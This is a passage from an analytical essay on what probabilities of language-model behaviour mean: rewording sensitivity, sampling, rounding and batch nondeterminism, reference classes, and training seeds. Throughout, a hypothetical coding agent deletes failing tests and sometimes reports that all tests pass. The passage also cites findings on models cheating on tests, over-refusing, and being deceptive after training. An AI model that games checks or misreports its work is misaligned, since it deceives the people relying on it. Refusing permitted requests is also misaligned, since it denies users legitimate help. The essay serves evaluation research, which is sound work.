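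Some starting distributions never lead to a probability of 1/2. If x starts at exactly 1/3, the observer sees left and right alternate forever, beginning with left. A computer that runs this map in ordinary binary arithmetic also fails to give 1/2 in the long run, because it stores a limited number of binary digits and each doubling uses one up. A typical starting number reaches 0 after about fifty steps, and every later observation is "left". A probability of 1/2 therefore requires a starting distribution that is smooth at the scale of the intervals that matter, and no distribution on a digital system is smooth at every scale.

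### When the starting distribution hardly matters

The example applies the method of arbitrary functions, the idea behind Hoefer's coin. Mathematicians including Henri Poincaré and Eberhard Hopf developed it. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, explains it with a wheel of fortune that has equal numbers of red and black sections, all the same size. The speed of the spin determines the colour, and the speeds that produce red and black form thin alternating bands like those of the coin.

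Strevens separates the wheel's contribution from that of the person spinning it. The wheel is "microconstant" if, within every small range of speeds, the same proportion of speeds leads to red. He calls this proportion the strike ratio. Here it is 1/2, but it would be 1/3 if only a third of the sections were red. The person's spins are "macroperiodic" if the density of their speeds is nearly flat over each small range. When both conditions hold, the probability of red is approximately the strike ratio, whatever the density looks like on a larger scale.

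In the doubling example, the bands for the nth observation are 1/2ⁿ wide. The density 2x varies a lot across the two bands of the first observation, but very little across any two neighbouring bands of the tenth.

Hopf pointed out that the bands on the wheel get thinner as the speed rises. In the limit of infinite speed, any density gives the strike ratio. Strevens replies that people do not spin wheels infinitely fast, and that the wheel's behaviour at speeds it never reaches is irrelevant to actual results. His example is a trickster who controls the spin so finely that red comes up 75% of the time. The wheel has the same bands as before, but the probability of red is no longer 1/2.

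The method requires a starting distribution but assumes little about it, and philosophers disagree about how to interpret that distribution. Werndl compares several interpretations in *Determinism and Indeterminism*. Wayne Myrvold takes the distribution to describe the credences that reasonable people could have about the starting state. Werndl objects that credences cannot explain why a system behaves as it does.

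Jacob Rosenthal explores defining the probability without the distribution, as the proportion of starting states that lead to the outcome. Werndl answers that one could build a machine that always launches the wheel at a speed that leads to the same colour.

Strevens uses only the frequencies of actual starting states. He also requires these frequencies to be robust, meaning that nearly all long series of spins that people could have made, but did not, would also have been macroperiodic. Werndl doubts that anyone can justify a measure over these hypothetical spins. She also thinks that scientists cannot use frequencies alone to predict the speeds of a person's future spins, as they do with a density.

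Werndl herself proposes that the starting distribution is a physical quantity describing a particular situation, such as how a certain person spins a certain wheel. This fits scientific practice well, but it leaves open what makes the quantity a probability and more than a summary of past spins. Werndl says only that the word "probability" covers different quantities in different contexts.

For the coding agent, the starting distribution is the input distribution, which gives the probabilities that different task files reach the system. The company can log the files it has received. But Strevens's robustness requirement still matters in practice, because the log covers last month's files and the company wants to know about next month's.

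### Do language models switch finely enough?

Suppose the million task files belong to 100 companies with 10,000 files each. If the 200 bad files are spread evenly, every company has two of them. The probability of a deletion is then 0.02% no matter which companies send work, as long as each picks evenly among its own files.

If one company owns all 200, its probability is 2% and everyone else's is 0. The overall probability is 1% if that company sends half the work and 0 if it sends none. Ordinary programs often fail on solid regions like this.

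Rare behaviour makes the condition harder to meet. At a rate of 0.02%, there is one bad file in 5,000 on average, so a neighbourhood has to contain tens of thousands of files before its share of bad files can settle near that rate. It is also unclear what counts as a neighbourhood of texts. Strevens notes that microconstancy depends on how one measures the starting conditions, and task files have no familiar scale like the one for speed. Researchers mostly use rewordings that keep a prompt's meaning, which are a reasonable but narrow substitute.

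In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with deterministic decoding. They reworded each question in several ways and used automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human reviewers agreed with those checks 92–98% of the time. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but it changed individual answers much more.

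Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, answered 16.9% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark correctly. Its score was also 16.9% when the researchers took the most common result across all wordings of each question. The original wording gave a different result from the most common one on 23% of the questions, including changes from a wrong answer to no answer. The score stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out.

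Small changes of wording change the models' results on some questions but not others. On school mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen-3 model gave conflicting results across wordings for 48% of the questions and the largest for 16%. Testing more wordings would probably raise the largest model's figure, because *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that consistency kept falling as the number of rewordings rose to five.

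On the same mathematics problems, all 13 models also scored lower on average across the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The models may do better on the published wording because it was in their training data. A user who copies questions from the benchmark is then a little like Strevens's trickster, since that user's inputs are concentrated where the model does unusually well.

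The probabilities that come from a coarser description are distinct from variation between runs of the same prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models choose 20 genes from one table of measurements. For some models, two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced lists with very little overlap, even though each prompt gave a highly stable list when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference between the lists may have been justified.

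Refusals are closer to the behaviour that safety evaluators study. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested two models at temperature zero on about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped into sets of rewordings. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%. The paper also scored each refusal by how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the five most similar prompts it had accepted. It counted refusals that scored at least 0.75 as "confused". These made up 40.88% of Mistral's refusals but only 0.40% of Qwen's.

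Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models with the same refusal rate can have very different boundaries between refusing and accepting. This is plausible, but their numbers are weak evidence for it. The average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, so the hundredfold gap comes largely from where the threshold lies. The score also ignores how many of a prompt's nearest neighbours the model refused. A refused prompt surrounded by other refused prompts could therefore score higher, because it can only be compared with distant accepted prompts. Counting how often the model refused some rewordings of a request and accepted others would be a more direct measure.

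*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) gives a clearer example of a region that depends on content. Small models refused more requests when the prompt began with a claim of legal authority, for example that the user was a lawyer. Rewording the lawyer's claim changed a Llama model's refusals from 11 to 12 out of 200 requests, and Apertus's from 34 to 57. With either wording, both models refused far more often than they did without such a claim. The refusal rate of a deployed model would therefore depend on how many of its users say they are lawyers.

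Different patterns of answers can produce the same stable overall rate. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what to attend to first in situations such as a dog and a watercolour both left out in the rain. Across 262 prompts and their rewordings, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the dog, or its equivalent, first. Answers that switched back and forth with small changes in wording would produce this result, but so would answers that never changed.

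Studies of models' internal numbers have found some places where tiny changes switch the output back and forth. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examined one where two tokens had almost equal scores, and found no smooth regions between the switches. But the researchers had constructed this near-tie, and the top token normally has a clear lead.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and then let the model generate text deterministically. The runs separated in sudden jumps, likely because under greedy decoding a small difference doesn't change the text until it changes which token scores highest, after which the two runs continue from different texts.

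The doubling map, by contrast, doubles every small error at each step. For language models, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the growth rate of errors during generation as an open problem. So we can't yet assume that generating a long answer smooths out the starting distribution as ten doublings do.

Taken together, these findings suggest that models are fine-grained in some places and solid in others, and that the amount of switching depends on the subject. One can write the probability of a behaviour B as

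P(B) = Σ_k w_k r_k

where w_k is the share of inputs of kind k, and r_k is the proportion of inputs of that kind that lead to B. If wording matters only in small, scattered ways, r_k will be much the same for users with different writing habits. Microconstancy across all inputs would also require r_k to be about the same for every kind, and then the shares w_k would not matter.

That requirement fails badly for cheating on tests. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of software repairs and 2.9% of puzzles. The probability that it cheats is therefore about 39% if half the tasks are repairs, and about 10% if one in ten is.

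### Choosing the behaviour category

Somebody has to choose the coarse description, and a different choice can give a different probability. List and Pivato claim that once people have chosen a level of description, the chances at that level do not depend on anyone's opinion. They do not claim that any level is objective. Similarly, Werndl holds that the right function for turning exact states into observed values depends on the situation, and she sees nothing wrong with that.

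The description "deletes a test" is easy to apply, because a short script can compare the test files before and after each run, and everyone who uses it will get the same count. Some cases are borderline, such as when an agent leaves a test in place but marks it as skipped. If our agent does this on another 300 files, the probability that it deletes a test is 0.02%, and the probability that it disables one, by deleting or skipping it, is 0.05%. Both numbers are correct, and a reader only needs to know which one a report gives.

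"Acts deceptively" is harder. Suppose the agent admits the deletion in its closing message on 150 of the 200 files, and on the other 50 writes only that all tests pass. One reviewer counts the 50 and reports 0.005%. Another thinks deception requires an intention to mislead, finds no evidence of one, and reports 0. The reviewers agree about what the agent wrote on every file but disagree about σ. The same message might also mislead one user but not another who had watched the agent work, so σ would have to depend on facts about the user as well as the output.

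List and Pivato allow for a σ that nobody can write down. A coarse category may be well defined even if its only exact description is an enormous list of states, or if no computer could work out which states belong to it in a reasonable time. They take this as a reason to use coarse concepts without first translating them into exact terms.

This answers the objection that deception cannot be a real category because it has no formula. It is less helpful if the category is not well defined, and the reviewers' disagreement is some evidence that it isn't. An evaluator may then be measuring only how often a particular reviewer or grading model applies the word "deceptive".

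A mechanical rule removes the disagreement but can mislabel answers. Anonto and colleagues identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "can't" and "sorry", which could also catch an answer that apologises and then helps. Faghih and colleagues labelled answers to the mathematics questions in two ways. The stronger models looked fairly steady when answers were labelled only as right or wrong, but more variation appeared when each different wrong number counted as a separate result.

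The choice of category also affects how much the probability depends on the users. Almost any rewording of a prompt could change whether the reply has an even number of characters, so the probability of an even number is probably close to 1/2 for nearly any group of users. Whether an agent deletes a test or misleads its user depends much more on what the task is about, and so on who is using it. The method of arbitrary functions therefore tends to work less well for the behaviours that matter most to evaluators.

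## What randomness and numerical noise add

So far, the coding agent has used greedy decoding on hardware that always adds numbers in the same order, so each task file leads to exactly one result. Commercial models usually sample their tokens and share hardware with other people's requests, and agents also read files and web pages that change. As a result, even a fixed task file can have a probability of deletion strictly between 0 and 1.

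### Sampling

Suppose the company turns sampling on. The agent has read a task file and is about to write its next command. The token "edit", which starts a command to repair the code, has a probability of 0.99, and the token "delete", which starts a command to remove the test, has a probability of 0.01. If nothing later in the run affects whether the test is deleted, the agent will delete it for about one seed in a hundred. This 1% is the file's elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed query produces a given behaviour when outputs are sampled.

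The number depends very little on where the seeds come from. A good pseudo-random number generator turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated values of u, so roughly 100 of any 10,000 consecutive seeds lead to a deletion. The company would see about the same frequency whether it took its seeds from a clock or a counter. In Strevens's terms the generator is microconstant, a property language models often lack when the subject of a prompt varies. But someone who tried the seeds in advance and picked a bad one could get a very different result, as the trickster does with the wheel of fortune.

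Sampling also changes what an overall rate of 0.02% means for users. The greedy agent deletes the test on the same 200 of the million files every time, while a sampling agent with the same overall rate could have a probability of 0.0002 of deleting it on every file. In one pass through all the files, the sampling agent would usually delete between 170 and 230 tests. In a second pass, it would almost certainly delete tests in a completely different set of files, since the expected overlap is 1,000,000 × 0.0002², or 0.04 files. A user who gets a deletion from the sampling agent can therefore run it again, but rerunning the greedy agent produces the same deletion.

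### Rounding

Rounding can change the output even without sampling. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with room for only two or three significant digits. Just above 1, the next number the format can hold is 1.0078125, and the computer rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

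- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 is 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078125.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 starts with 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

Suppose that, on another task file, these three numbers add up to the score of "delete", and that the score of "edit" is exactly 1. In exact arithmetic, with no other token in contention, "delete" has a probability of 50.1% and "edit" has 49.9%. If the hardware adds the two small numbers first, "delete" wins by 1.0078125 to 1. If it adds the 1 earlier, the scores tie. The software breaks ties in favour of whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, and if that is "edit", the agent edits. (Real scores are sums of thousands of products, and hardware usually keeps extra digits until a sum is finished, so one sum rarely goes this far wrong. But the numbers pass through dozens of layers, with more rounding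 in each.)

The software around the model runs the finished text as a command. After "edit", the agent opens the source file, finds the bug and fixes it. After "delete", it removes the test, runs the remaining ones, which all pass, and stops. Hydari and Iqbal give a similar example, in which a data agent selects records with the status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries look alike but can return quite different data.

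Yuan and colleagues also give a real example in which a model's most probable word changed between two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

Rounding matters most when tokens are nearly tied. With only two tokens, the softmax gives one of them probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is its lead in score. A small change δ in the lead changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.02, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.005, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only about 0.0002.

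Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They tested four models on four types of chip, running exam questions 50 times in each setting alongside varying sets of other questions. They compared token probabilities only up to the point where any of the runs produced different text. The probabilities varied most when they lay between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range, as the softmax explanation predicts. Over the 50 runs, the probability moved by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the leading candidate tokens, and by as much as 5% for roughly 1% of them.

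A middling probability is not enough for rounding to flip a greedy choice. A token at 80% with a single rival at 20% leads by about 1.4 in score, far more than rounding normally changes. With sampling on, rounding slightly shifts the boundaries between the tokens' stretches, so it changes the token only if u falls very close to a boundary. Fu and colleagues expect this to noticeably affect sampled text. It can change what a particular seed produces, but it probably has little effect on the elicitation probability, because an unknown seed already varies the text far more.

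### Other people's requests

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same result, so rounding alone does not explain why the same prompt gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, demonstrates this with a test in which a graphics chip multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and produced identical results each time.

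The order of addition varies because servers process several requests together, in a batch, to make full use of the hardware. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums for its own share of the requests. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum between several cores and then adds their partial results. The number of other users' requests therefore affects the rounding, though their content does not affect the answer.

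Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the routines for the main calculations with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same. Because the model and prompt did not change, this is strong evidence that the differences arose because batch size affected the order of addition.

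Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three smaller models in the number formats BF16, FP16 and FP32, with batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests. FP16 stores three more binary digits of precision than BF16, and FP32 stores sixteen more. Yuan and colleagues compared the same formats across 12 set-ups, combining two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. The accuracy figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with greedy decoding.

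| Measurement | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri: first token changes with batch size | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Khatri: runs on different tokens by token 20 | 25% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Yuan and colleagues: standard deviation of accuracy, AIME 2024 | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Yuan and colleagues: standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |

Khatri gave the models raw text, such as a film review, without the usual chat formatting. That leaves the continuation very open and may make near-ties more common than in ordinary use. The large AIME figure of 9 points amounts to only about three problems, because that mathematics test has 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the model's text differed between set-ups for over 90% of problems in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about a point. As with the rewordings in the previous section, many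 individual answers can change while the overall rate stays almost the same.

The effect of batch size itself is less clear. Fu and colleagues, who used a single chip and changed the accompanying questions, found more variation with larger batches. Yuan and colleagues, who changed the number of chips, found more with smaller batches. Because the set-ups differed, each finding could be right for its own.

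Khatri also found that the noise typically grew by only about 1% from one layer of the model to the next, far less than errors grow in the doubling map. The large differences appeared once a token had changed. Khatri tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that developers use to monitor deployed models by reading their internal numbers. A probe's classification changed in at most 0.15% of cases when two runs had produced the same tokens, and in 12.9% when the tokens differed.

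Safety evaluators care more about changes in behaviour than changes in wording. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request again. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1 and still 7.8% at temperature zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero and interpreted it as a sign of nondeterministic behaviour. But a deterministic model that always failed on the same 5.5% of prompts would have the same average, so the average alone doesn't show nondeterminism. The flip rate is better evidence because it compares runs of the same prompt.

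### The cost of repeatable answers

Providers could remove most of this noise, but doing so would slow their servers down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. Yuan and colleagues estimate that running everything in 32-bit precision (FP32) doubles memory use and running time. Even then, the text differed between set-ups for 2.2% of the MATH500 problems. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

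Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how much deterministic mode slows SGLang, a widely used serving program. Across eight workloads, SGLang produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in this mode. The mode also slows down users who do not need it, because every request in a batch goes through the same routines. With 11 requests in a batch, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode and 415 in deterministic mode, even if only one of the 11 users had asked for repeatable output.

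Their own system, LLM-42, lets the server generate text at full speed, then checks each request that needs repeatable output by recalculating the latest tokens in groups of a fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the checked version. In the same test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second. This works because flips are rare. More than half of the requests in one trial needed no correction.

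An evaluator can therefore get repeatable answers with modest overhead if the provider installs such a system. Customers cannot install it themselves, and their runs will still vary if the provider uses it only for evaluations.

### Tools, clocks and live data

Agents have further sources of variation that no seed or arithmetic routine controls. Hydari and Iqbal list changing databases and web pages, clocks, failed connections and the replies of other people. For example, if the coding agent runs the tests with a time limit, a slow test might exceed the limit on a busy machine, and the agent would see a failure that it would not have seen an hour earlier.

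In terms of the function M, this variation is a change in the input x, but users usually say that they gave the agent the same task twice and it did something different. To tell the two kinds of variation apart, Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the environment with snapshots or replaying recorded tool results.

Replay works only for commands that the agent gave in the original run. If a rounding difference makes the agent open a different file, the recording contains no output for that command, and the tester needs a working copy of the whole environment.

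### Does noise change anything in principle?

With the weights and the full input fixed, but the seed and the order of arithmetic left open, the probability of a behaviour B is

P(B | w, x) = Σ P(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a) for which M(w, x, s, a) shows B.

This can be any number from 0 to 1. One could argue that nothing has changed in principle, because each pair (s, a) still gives only one output. A seeded draw is a calculation, and the traffic on the server determines the batches. Thinking Machines Lab calls the server deterministic because the same set of requests always gets the same answers, even though each user sees the answers vary.

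Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ask in *Stochastic CHAOS* whether "same input" should include the hardware, the software version and the rest of the batch. If it should, a user who sends a prompt twice has specified only part of the input. The 1% for the file with "edit" and "delete" then also comes from coarse-graining, because it is an average over seeds and batches, just as the 0.02% is an average over the contents of the files.

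The argument on the other side is that nobody may have the details needed to predict a hosted model's output in advance. The engineer who tried a file at nine o'clock knew what would happen at noon because she had a copy of everything that mattered. A customer of a hosted model cannot see other customers' requests, and the provider sees them only as they arrive. Busy servers add requests to a batch and remove them while generating text, so the batch that affects the 300th token of an answer may include a request that nobody had typed when the answer began. Even a complete record of the server up to the start of the answer would not determine the output.

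List and Pivato's test is whether a probability would remain even with perfect records at the chosen level. At the level of the server and its requests, a probability that comes from future batches passes this test. A probability that comes from sampling may fail, because if the server stores the state of its random number generator, a complete record includes that state, which already determines the next draw. The accidental noise from batching therefore has a better claim to be chance than the deliberate randomness of sampling.

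Noise does not affect Schaffer's argument about whether a deterministic world has chances between 0 and 1, because he would reply that the exact state of the world includes the people who are about to type. But noise makes it harder to replace the probability with knowledge of what the system will do. A trial run on a private machine settles what the greedy agent will do with a file, but a trial run on a shared server is much weaker evidence, particularly if the file leads to a near-tie.

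Another weakness of the probabilities that come from batches is that they depend on the server's traffic. The 8 answers in 1,000 that said "New York City" reflect the batch sizes that happened to occur during the test. A server that handled one request at a time would presumably give the same continuation every time, and a different pattern of traffic could make the rarer one common. When a token is sampled, the softmax gives it a probability that hardly depends on the traffic, and anyone with the weights can check it. So a failure rate measured at temperature zero on a shared server partly reflects the server's traffic, while one measured with sampling mostly reflects the model and its settings.

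### What a greedy test can miss

Evaluators often use greedy decoding because it makes results easier to repeat, but many of the models they test sample tokens in deployment. Joshi and colleagues show how greedy tests can miss a failure. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful answer in 1% of sampled runs, but the greedy answer is safe. A greedy test would put the risk at zero, and repeating it would give the same answer unless rounding changed a token.

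Each sampled run is safe with probability 0.99, so 16 independent runs are all safe with probability 0.99¹⁶ = 0.851. The probability that at least one is harmful is therefore about 15%. A user who keeps pressing "regenerate" can easily reach 16 runs, as can a product that drafts several answers and picks one. The probability of at least one harmful answer passes 50% at 69 runs.

A greedy test can miss harmful answers even when they make up much more than 1% of sampled answers. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 40%, and three different openings of a harmful answer have 20% each. Greedy decoding picks the refusal because its first token is the most likely, but 60% of sampled answers are harmful. If the 40% token instead opens a harmful answer and the other three open refusals, the model fails the greedy test every time, even though most sampled answers are safe.

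Joshi and colleagues conclude that a safety assessment based only on greedy decoding is incomplete. This is right for models that people use with sampling. If the deployed model also uses greedy decoding and runs with the same arithmetic, a greedy test gives the correct answer for the prompts it covers. But as they also mention, an attacker who finds one prompt that works on such a model can reuse it with the same result every time.

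*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1 for each of 313 harmful requests. A grading model scored how harmful the answers were. Depending on the model, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times higher with sampling. Sampling also changed the order of some models in the safety ranking. With so many samples, however, the count is very sensitive to mistakes by the grader. If every answer were safe, a grader that marked one in 10,000 as harmful would still flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests.

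## How the reference class sets the number

A different reference class can give a very different frequency for the same model. The coding agent with greedy decoding, for example, deletes the failing test on the same 200 of the million task files every time. Suppose that 10,000 of the million files contain legacy code (old code that people still use but rarely rewrite), and that 150 of the 200 files where the agent deletes the test are among them.

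- If someone picks evenly from all the files, the probability of a deletion is 200/1,000,000, or 0.02%.
- Within legacy code it is 150/10,000, or 1.5%.
- Among the other 990,000 files it is 50/990,000, or about 0.005%.
- If 20% of the files that users send are legacy code, and users pick evenly within each kind, it is 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.005%, or about 0.30%.
- For one named file, it is 0 or 1.

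A company that tested the agent on evenly drawn files and then sold it to users with 20% legacy code would see about 15 times as many deletions as it expected. (Software engineers call a description of such traffic an operational profile.)

The reference class problem is that an event belongs to many classes with different rates, and it is often unclear which rate to use as its probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable data. His rule gives a legacy file a probability of 1.5% rather than 0.02%, but it doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose 20,000 files have slow tests, and the agent deletes the test in 160 of them, or 0.8%. If the next file is legacy code with slow tests, the probability that the agent deletes its test could be 1.5% or 0.8%, depending on the class.

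| Kind of file | Files | Deletions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy, slow tests | 4,000 | 130 | 3.25% |
| Legacy, fast tests | 6,000 | 20 | 0.33% |
| Other, slow tests | 16,000 | 30 | 0.19% |
| Other, fast tests | 974,000 | 20 | 0.002% |

Here an engineer can look at the overlap itself, where the rate is 3.25%, more than twice either of the other two. She could then divide the 4,000 files by, for example, programming language or customer. Wesley Salmon wanted a class to be homogeneous, so that no further division changes the rate. For a deterministic agent, this standard again leaves only the trivial probabilities 0 and 1, because any class that contains both good and bad files can be split into the good ones and the bad ones.

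Often there is no data on the overlap between reference classes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a well-known puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are former boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% based on all spectators, 10% based on the former scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

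In fact, these figures imply that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one person must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. The puzzle needs at least eleven paying spectators for his case to be uncertain. The slip is easy to miss, and it shows that a few group totals can sometimes settle an individual case.

### Why the problem is not only for frequentists

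The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that nearly every interpretation of probability has a reference class problem. The problem is easiest to see in frequentism, which defines probability as the frequency of an outcome within a class.

The classical interpretation counts equally possible outcomes, and someone has to decide what the outcomes are. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of two coins. The probability of two heads is 1/3 if the outcomes are no heads, one head and two heads, but 1/4 if each coin is recorded separately. People who think of probability as the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis must say which evidence they mean. On the propensity interpretation, a probability belongs to a type of set-up, and "the agent with a legacy file" is a different type from "the agent with this file".

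Subjectivists can avoid the reference class problem by allowing any credences that obey the rules of probability. Hájek objects that this leaves it unclear why anyone should use such credences as a guide. If subjectivists add that credences should follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. "The probability of a deletion" is then incomplete, like "the distance to Paris", until we say what it is conditional on. Textbooks usually define conditional probability by a ratio, P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B), which makes unconditional probabilities the basic ones. Hájek objects that the ratio is undefined when B has probability zero, and that some conditional probabilities exist even when the unconditional ones don't. The coding agent is an example of the second point. The probability of a deletion given a legacy file drawn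 uniformly at random is 1.5%, even if nobody has any idea how often users will send legacy code.

Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* that every interpretation of probability uses some notion of conditional probability, so any of them could make this change. It would also weaken Glynn's argument from causation, which depends on a division by zero that doesn't occur if conditional probability doesn't come from a ratio.

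Hájek's proposal explains how 0.02%, 1.5% and 0.30% can all be correct, but not which of them an engineer should use. In *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (2011), Ismael defines the chance of an event at a given time as its probability conditional on all of history up to then. She compares this with probabilities conditional on the history of Australia before 2001. Those satisfy the same axioms, but anyone who relied on them would ignore most of what people can find out.

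People do make this mistake. Roth and Tolbert retell a story by the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of a Washington club whose attendants were mostly black. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so his clothes were far better evidence than his race of whether he was an attendant.

Ismael's rule picks out a single class, but in a deterministic world the probability it gives is always 0 or 1. She designed it for quantum theory, where the laws leave some outcomes undetermined even given all of history. The engineer needs a rule for someone who knows only part of the history.

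### Classes that contain other models

All the classes so far vary the file and keep the weights the same. Other classes vary the model, and might contain models trained with different seeds, checkpoints from one training run (copies of the weights that developers save along the way), or the versions a company has released.

The results can be laid out in a table with a row for each model, a column for each file, and a mark wherever that model deletes the test in that file. The agent's 0.02% is the fraction of cells marked in its row. The fraction marked in a column is the share of models that fail on that file. Dawid has a similar example about a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could sensibly be his failure rate across all his exams or the failure rate of all students on this exam, and the two usually differ.

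An average over the whole table can hide large differences between models. With ten models and a million files, 2,000 marks give an average of 0.02%, whether every model has 200 of them or one model has all 2,000. A company that picks one of the ten at random should expect 200 deletions per million files in both cases, but in the second it has a 90% probability of picking a model that never deletes a test.

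Claims about deception often confuse how frequently training produces deceptive models with how confident someone is that a particular model is deceptive. "10% of training runs would yield a deceptive model" is a claim about many possible runs, most of which will never happen. An engineer who knows this and nothing else about a model can reasonably be 10% confident that it is deceptive. But suppose she runs an audit that catches half of all deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the model passes, her credence should fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5.3%, even though the share of training runs that would yield a deceptive model is still 10%.

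A credence of 10% can also exist without any variation between runs. Another engineer might be 10% confident that the training method always produces deceptive models, and 90% confident that it never does.

The difference matters to a company considering retraining. If each run independently has a 10% chance of producing a deceptive model, ten runs will produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and replacing a deceptive model with a fresh run will work nine times in ten. On the other engineer's view, ten runs have only a 10% chance of producing any deceptive models, but if they do, retraining with another seed will never help.

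*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) five times, changing only the seed. The models became substantially more harmful every time, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The models sampled their answers in this comparison, so some of the gap may come from sampling.

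*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three fine-tuning seeds to study human-like cognitive biases in language models. It traces the biases mainly to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It notes that few researchers compare seeds, because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

Repeating the pretraining can make much more difference. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained models with 266 seeds, fine-tuned them, and measured how well they generalised. One test combined each of seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds. Models from the better pretraining seeds never scored below 0.31, and models from the bad ones never scored above 0.10. In a larger test with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance.

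Developers could not have spotted the bad seeds from the pretraining loss, the usual measure of progress, because the gap remained even between models with almost the same loss. Reusing a good seed's starting weights would not have fixed the problem either, because a seed also sets the order of the training data, and the results depended on the combination. A seed's performance was almost unrelated to how well its starting weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12).

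So "the share of training runs" also depends on the choice of reference class. A developer with a bad pretraining seed could repeat the fine-tuning fourteen times, get fourteen poor models, and wrongly blame the method. Someone who says that 10% of runs would yield a deceptive model should say whether the runs start from scratch or from an existing pretrained model. For the largest models, the share of runs from scratch is mostly guesswork, because nobody pretrains them hundreds of times. These papers measured generalisation, harmfulness and bias, not deception, which could vary more or less than any of them.

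### Starting from individual forecasts

Dawid tries to get from group rates to individual risks using the example of Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying within a year. An insurer can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits. Each further detail changes the rate and shrinks the group, until only Sam is left. Dawid sees little reason to expect the rate to settle along the way at a "deep" risk that belongs to Sam himself. For the coding agent, the rate does eventually settle, at 0 or 1.

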